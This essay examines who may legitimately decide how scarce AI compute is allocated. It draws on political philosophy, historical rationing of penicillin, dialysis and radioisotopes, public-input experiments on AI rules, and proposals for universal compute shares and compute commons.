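John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody can come under another person's political power without consenting to it. On this view, people are their own masters, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to rule them. A sale of GPU-hours involves a simple form of consent, since the buyer and the owner both agreed to it. A laboratory can claim similar consent from its users, who accept its terms when they open an account.

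David Hume argued in 1748 that staying in a country doesn't amount to consenting to its government, because most people have no real choice. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks whether agreeing to terms and conditions gives a company authority over its users, and concedes that consent has some role. Consent counts for less when every good alternative has similar terms, and it covers only users. A patient in Kisumu who never agreed to any terms could die because a laboratory used its compute for something else.

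Elections give a say to people who aren't customers, but only to a country's own voters. In June, officials serving the elected American president shut foreigners out of Fable, and those foreigners had no vote in the election. If everyone affected by an allocation should have a say, then the choice between tuberculosis and obesity needs the agreement of patients in nearly every country, and no existing institution could ask them.

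### Good results

A cure for tuberculosis would help patients just as much if an unelected executive had chosen to look for it. In a more careful version of this thought, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when following it leads people to act better, by reasons that already apply to them, than relying on their own judgement would. Patients follow a pharmacist's advice on doses for this reason, and a laboratory unusually good at picking problems could claim authority on the same basis.

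A procedure's results can also be a reason against it. At the current death rate from tuberculosis, a consultation that delayed a cure by one month would lead to more than 80,000 additional deaths.

Judging an allocation by its results is difficult because people must first agree on which results are good. Someone who thinks obesity matters more than tuberculosis will judge the same allocation differently from someone who thinks the opposite. Results also arrive years later, but the losing applicants want a reason when the decision is made.

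*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) adds an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed about the results. When some people hold power over others, they limit the others' freedom, make the relationship unequal, and keep people from deciding together about their shared life. Lazar accepts that the benefits might outweigh these objections. He thinks the objections disappear only if the right people hold the power and use it in the right way.

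Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps could work well on phones only through a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a decentralised version, which protected privacy but could not help health workers who traced contacts by hand. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar argues that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made the choice.

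### Fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a standard of fair procedure called accountability for reasonableness. According to *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting*, they developed it for American health maintenance organisations, which are insurers that also organise care and have to decide which treatments to pay for.

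Ethical principles rarely settle such decisions. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* explains that many people agree the neediest patients deserve some priority, even if total health suffers, but disagree on how much. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, Daniels and Sabin start from the premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. They also distinguish the right decision from the legitimate one. For example, someone who believes a defendant is guilty can still accept an acquittal after a fair trial.

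*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* defines four conditions that a process has to meet. The examples in the last column apply them to the invented pool.

| Condition | Requirement | For the 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can see the decisions and the reasons for them | The owner publishes each award and explains it |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people accept as relevant | Expected benefit counts, and a friendship with the drug company doesn't |
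| Revision and appeal | People can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it | The virologists show that half an award is useless to them |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure of the other three | An auditor or regulator checks the owner |

In this framework, fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another. Two committees could meet the conditions and still reach different rankings, with one favouring the drug company and the other the Kenyan group.

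The relevance condition matters most and is the easiest to manipulate. The owner might say that an applicant's bid is relevant because revenue pays for more chips. The Kenyan group would answer that its budget has no bearing on how important tuberculosis is. Both positions are reasonable, and if the owner also decides who counts as fair-minded, the framework will approve whatever the owner already wanted to do.

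There is evidence that procedure matters to the people a decision affects. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly. The June directive failed in this respect, since the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific reasons. Merit review does better. UKRI, for instance, sends applicants their reviews.

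### Whether a company can qualify

Daniels and Sabin wrote for insurers, many of them private, so they thought a company could ration legitimately if it followed a fair procedure. Lazar and Abiri doubt that procedure is enough. Lazar judges power by its purpose, how it is used and who holds it, and argues that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. In *Lecture I* (2024) he asks what democratic authority AI laboratories could claim for pursuing such a disruptive technology at all.

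Abiri's main evidence is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post and publishes reasoned opinions. Such a board can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify the company's authority to make them. The same would be true of an excellent appeals panel that a laboratory set up for biologists it had refused. The mathematics advisory group provides even less legitimacy because it decides nothing.

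The disagreement narrows once rules must be enforced from outside the company. A company that regulates itself has no outside authorisation to choose which problems its AI works on. If a legislature writes the rules and a regulator enforces them, the public has in effect delegated that choice, much as it delegates some decisions to licensed insurers. Abiri wants something close to this, with binding public law over companies' rulebooks and ways for the affected public to contest them.

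Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, which develops powerful AI systems, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task of alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the one true morality. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies John Rawls's view that principles of justice govern a society's main institutions. Gabriel argues that once AI systems become part of how those institutions work, all of them, even privately owned ones, need a public justification, must support citizens' rights, and should be judged partly by what they do for the worst-off.

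Rawls suggested choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in society. Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tried this in 2023 with 2,508 people. Participants played a game in which members of a group harvested trees from better or worse starting positions. They chose whether an AI assistant's rule would be to raise the group's total harvest or to help the worst-off player. Those who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off player more often than those who did.

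Someone who did not know whether they would be a tuberculosis patient in Kisumu or a well-paid office worker in Boston would probably favour the Kenyan group more than the auction did. But little is at stake in a choice about trees in a short game, and people have not actually agreed to what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

### Penicillin in wartime

American officials faced a similar problem in 1943, when there was far too little penicillin for everyone it could save. The War Production Board reserved the supply for the Army, the Navy, the Public Health Service and research, according to *Penicillin and the American Public*. A committee under Chester Keefer, a professor of medicine in Boston, decided which civilians could get the drug. It limited civilian treatment to infections that interested the military and that doctors had evidence penicillin could treat.

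Keefer and A. N. Richards, who headed the government's wartime medical research committee, also limited what the public could learn. Richards thought it cruel to raise people's hopes when injured soldiers were getting what little there was, but newspapers raised them anyway. A father phoned the *New York Journal-American* about his baby daughter Patricia, who was dying of a blood infection, and an editor persuaded an official at the War Production Board to release some of the drug. A car with a police escort delivered it four hours later, and by the next morning she was much better, Time's *Medicine* reported.

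Requests for penicillin then poured in, many to the White House. Marie Barker, a 19-year-old from Chicago, wrote to Eleanor Roosevelt. Doctors judged that penicillin could not save her because the infection had reached her heart, and she died without receiving it.

Most people could accept Keefer's reasons, which were medical benefit and the needs of an army at war, but his rule didn't hold for everybody. A family with a newspaper's support could get around the committee. Other families had never heard of penicillin and so didn't know to ask for it, an inequality that secrecy made worse.

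The committee's medical rule also turned out to be too strict. In 1944 Leo Loewe, a physician in Brooklyn, reported curing patients with bacterial infections of the heart with much larger doses. A formal way to challenge the rule might have brought such evidence forward sooner, although each of those patients used enough of the drug to treat several others.

Increased penicillin production solved the problem before anyone reformed the committee. Hospitals could buy limited amounts of the drug from May 1944, and it was on sale through normal trade from March 1945.

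### Dialysis in Seattle

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist in Seattle, devised a permanent tube that let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly, so people with failed kidneys could live for years. The treatment centre that opened in January 1962 had three machines, enough for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*.

Its doctors thought the choice of patients should reflect the community, so the county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous people, including a banker, a minister, a housewife and a labour leader. The doctors advised them to exclude children and anyone over 45, but gave no other guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one doctor told Alexander (1962), whose article in *Life* magazine made the committee famous.

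The members considered a lottery, then settled on a list of criteria that included income, net worth, education, occupation, number of dependants and "future potential". They limited the programme to residents of Washington state because state taxes had paid for the research. In the discussion Alexander reconstructed, they had two places for five people. A surgeon was impressed that one candidate was active in his church. The labour leader pointed out that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. The committee chose the churchgoing businessman and an aircraft worker with six children, and passed over a chemist, an accountant and a housewife who couldn't afford to move to Seattle.

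In 1967 the law professor Jesse Dukeminier and the psychiatrist David Sanders attacked the committee for measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They didn't know which selection rule was best, but thought every other rule they had considered was better than comparing people's social worth case by case.

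The committee had more public involvement than Keefer's but fared worse. Its seven local members could represent the community's prejudices as well as its values. They worked without rules debated in advance, and rejected patients, who had only weeks to live, could not appeal.

In 2009, a subcommittee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should get ventilators in a flu pandemic rejected judgements of social worth outright. It treated a narrower idea, putting health workers first because they will save others, as highly controversial and in need of good evidence. OpenAI's case for giving hacking tools to defenders first relies on the same reasoning, so it needs evidence that the chosen defenders do protect other people.

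In South Africa's Western Cape, where the public service could not afford long-term dialysis for everyone, doctors used accountability for reasonableness to write their guidelines. According to *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness*, patients, lawyers, ethicists and laypeople helped, the provincial health department adopted the guidelines as policy, and patients could appeal. The main criterion was whether a patient was suitable for a transplant, since that would free a dialysis machine. Social factors still counted, so the guidelines kept the kind of judgement that had caused the trouble in Seattle, but patients could read and contest it.

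Seattle stopped selecting dialysis patients in 1971, when state money, insurance and donations covered everyone who was medically eligible. A law signed in October 1972 extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most Americans with kidney failure from July 1973. According to the National Academies' *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991), this relieved doctors and officials of having to ration treatment by patients' ability to pay. The law also changed who counted as eligible. An official committee had predicted fewer than 40 new patients a year per million people, but the figure eventually reached about 400. New data centres may not end the rationing of compute, because demand is likely to grow in a similar way as compute gets easier to obtain and researchers find more uses for it.

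### Radioisotopes and foreign requests

Radioisotopes are unstable forms of chemical elements that researchers can follow through a body or a chemical reaction by their radiation. In August 1946 the US government began selling isotopes from a reactor built for the atomic bomb project. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the programme and had sent out nearly 64,000 shipments by 1955, according to *Life Atomic* (Creager, 2013). Panels of scientists reviewed the requests, and a separate panel dealt with uses in patients.

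Foreign scientists could not buy the programme's radioisotopes at first. By mid-1947 it had 96 unfilled foreign requests, 73 of them for medical research and treatment. *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009) traces the argument among the five commissioners, whom the president had nominated. None of these isotopes could directly help to build a bomb. But working with them would give other countries experience useful for atomic energy, and the commission couldn't control where the isotopes ended up. On the other hand, refusing would give unfriendly countries material for propaganda, and Canada had just started its own reactor.

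On 19 August 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to export radioisotopes. Lewis Strauss, who dissented, thought the possible military use outweighed every benefit. The State Department had to approve each country, and recipients had to report twice a year, use the material only as stated and open their laboratories to visiting scientists. Creager points out that these conditions also let the United States gather intelligence on other countries' nuclear work. By the end of 1948 the commission had sent 356 shipments abroad, about 90% of them for medicine or physiology.

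Strauss kept watching the shipping records, and in 1949 he found that a tiny amount of radioactive iron had gone to a Norwegian defence laboratory for research on steel that might be used in jet engines. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper charged in congressional hearings that this broke the terms President Truman had announced. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who chaired the commission's scientific advisers, testified that isotopes were no more useful for military atomic work than a shovel. The commission kept its policy, though the hearings damaged its leaders. A few months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and Britain and Canada were soon selling isotopes with fewer restrictions.

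| | Penicillin | Dialysis | Radioisotopes abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Medical experts for wartime agencies | Seven laypeople and professionals | Five presidential appointees |
| Main reasons | Medical benefit, military need | Family, work, means, character | Diplomacy, science, security |
| Public knowledge | Restricted at first | Criteria reported in the press | Policy announced by the president |
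| How losers objected | Letters and newspapers | No route | Diplomats, press and colleagues |
| What ended the shortage or ban | More production | More money | A vote, then rival suppliers |

The isotope programme had the best democratic credentials of the three. A law defined the commission's job, the Senate had confirmed its members and Congress questioned them in public. It also handled dual use sensibly, by attaching conditions to the material instead of banning it. Yet the people who lost most in 1946 and 1947 were foreign biologists, who had no formal role in these decisions. They got their isotopes because American officials decided that refusing them was bad for the United States.

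### Asking the public about AI

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", or ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. Some of the winners used AI to find statements that opposing groups could both support. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it.

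Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", its term for the written principles on which it trains a model, and used it to train a small model. This constitution overlapped with the company's own by about half. The model matched a standard one on language and mathematics tests and showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as disability.

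The public can write usable rules, but Anthropic still chose the question, screened the participants for some familiarity with AI, removed some statements and decided how to turn the rest into principles.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, and had changed some passages of its published rules that respondents disagreed with. In January 2026 Anthropic issued a much longer constitution for Claude, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. Neither company has given the public a binding vote.

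Participants in these exercises discussed how a model should answer, but not which problems it should work on or who should get computing time. By contrast, from 1989 residents of Porto Alegre in Brazil helped decide how the city spent part of its investment budget. A public computing centre could similarly set aside a tenth of its hours for the public to help allocate.

Polls suggest that people want AI to be controlled but don't much trust the government or companies to do it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. In Gallup's polling that year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and more people wanted independent experts to test AI than wanted the government or companies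 to do it.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. These surveys predate the American interventions of 2026, which have probably not raised trust in the United States. They also covered regulation and safety, and a person who trusts independent experts to test a model may not want them to choose whether it works on tuberculosis or obesity.

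### A share for everyone

A government could give each person some compute and let them decide how to use it, instead of choosing a better committee. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, gives a reason to do this. He is a British writer who keeps using up his $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription and can't comfortably afford the $100 plan. This is an annoyance for him, but he argues that if people come to depend on AI agents to manage money or negotiate over benefits, those who can buy more compute will be able to do more of everything, and the poorest will fall further behind.

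In May 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", the best-known proposal for giving everyone a share of a future model's capacity. People could use their share, sell it, or donate it to something like cancer research.

Suppose the invented pool belongs to a town of 100,000 people, each of whom gets one hour. If they can sell their hours, the drug company, the security firm and the ministry buy the same hours as in the auction, at the same $3 each. The town earns $300,000, or $3 per person, and no hours go to tuberculosis. Giving people equal shares that they can sell changes who gets the money, but not which problems the AI works on.

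Donations would change that a little. If a tenth of the residents gave their hour to the Kenyan group, it would have 10,000 hours, a quarter of what it needs, and the ministry would get 20,000 instead of 30,000. Each donor would give up $3. If the town forbade selling, every problem that needs thousands of hours would depend on people pooling their shares and on somebody running the pool.

An equal share has a strong claim to legitimacy because nobody has to judge anybody's worth, so it avoids what went wrong in Seattle. But a town is an easy case, and most proposals leave open who would get a share. An American entitlement would give the patient in Kisumu nothing, and a worldwide one would require every country with data centres to hand over part of their output.

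### Compute as a commons

The political economist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize for showing that communities can run shared resources without privatizing them or putting the state in charge. Others had assumed that a shared pasture would inevitably be overgrazed, because each herder gains the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Ostrom found fisheries, irrigation systems and alpine pastures that their users had managed for centuries, and drew eight design principles from the ones that lasted. Garrido-Merchán (2026) restates these principles for data, models and compute in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. The difficulties in the last column are specific to a shared pool of chips.

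| Principle | For a compute pool | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A defined stock of hours and a list of members | Somebody draws up the list |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match what members put in | Members pay in money, chips or work | Poor members have least to contribute |
| Those affected can change the rules | Members vote on allocation | Patients aren't members |
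| Monitoring that answers to members | Members audit usage | Operators see hours used, not purposes |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then fewer hours, then expulsion | A warning is too mild for some misuse |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A members' panel | Few people can judge both fusion and virology |
| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | The law recognises the cooperative | An export order can override membership |
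| Nested layers | University pools inside national ones | Each layer adds another decision |

Unlike herders sharing a pasture, members of a compute commons can't destroy it through overuse, because a chip that runs all night is ready again in the morning. Their main problems are who goes first and who pays for new chips.

Garrido-Merchán counts the American NAIRR and Europe's EuroHPC among existing efforts to pool compute, and regards users' power to change the rules as the sharpest difference between a commons and a company or regulator. By that test, neither programme is a commons yet, because agencies write the rules. Britain's distributed peer review comes slightly closer, since applicants score each other's applications, though under UKRI's criteria.

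Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, supports treating compute and models as public infrastructure on Ostrom's lines, but also identifies the main limit of this approach. Public compute cooperatives, Lovén writes, "shift gatekeeping from capital markets to allocation-rule design, not eliminate it". Whoever drafts the cooperative's rules, rather than investors, decides who gets chips. If the cooperative offers a company's closed model, the company remains a gatekeeper too. If it offers only open models without enough chips, the owners of the chips keep control. Lovén would therefore tie open models to compute, for example by requiring cooperatives to provide both.

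Transferring control over an AI system's use from a laboratory to a cooperative can still be worthwhile. A university that dislikes a laboratory's usage policy can only complain or leave, but as a member of a cooperative it could propose a different rule and win the vote. How much this helps depends on who the members are.

Suppose 100 European universities share the invented pool equally, at 1,000 hours each, and the Kenyan group asks to join and receive the 40,000 hours it requested. Granting the request would take 400 hours from each existing member. The members could vote no and publish their reasons while following all eight of Ostrom's principles.
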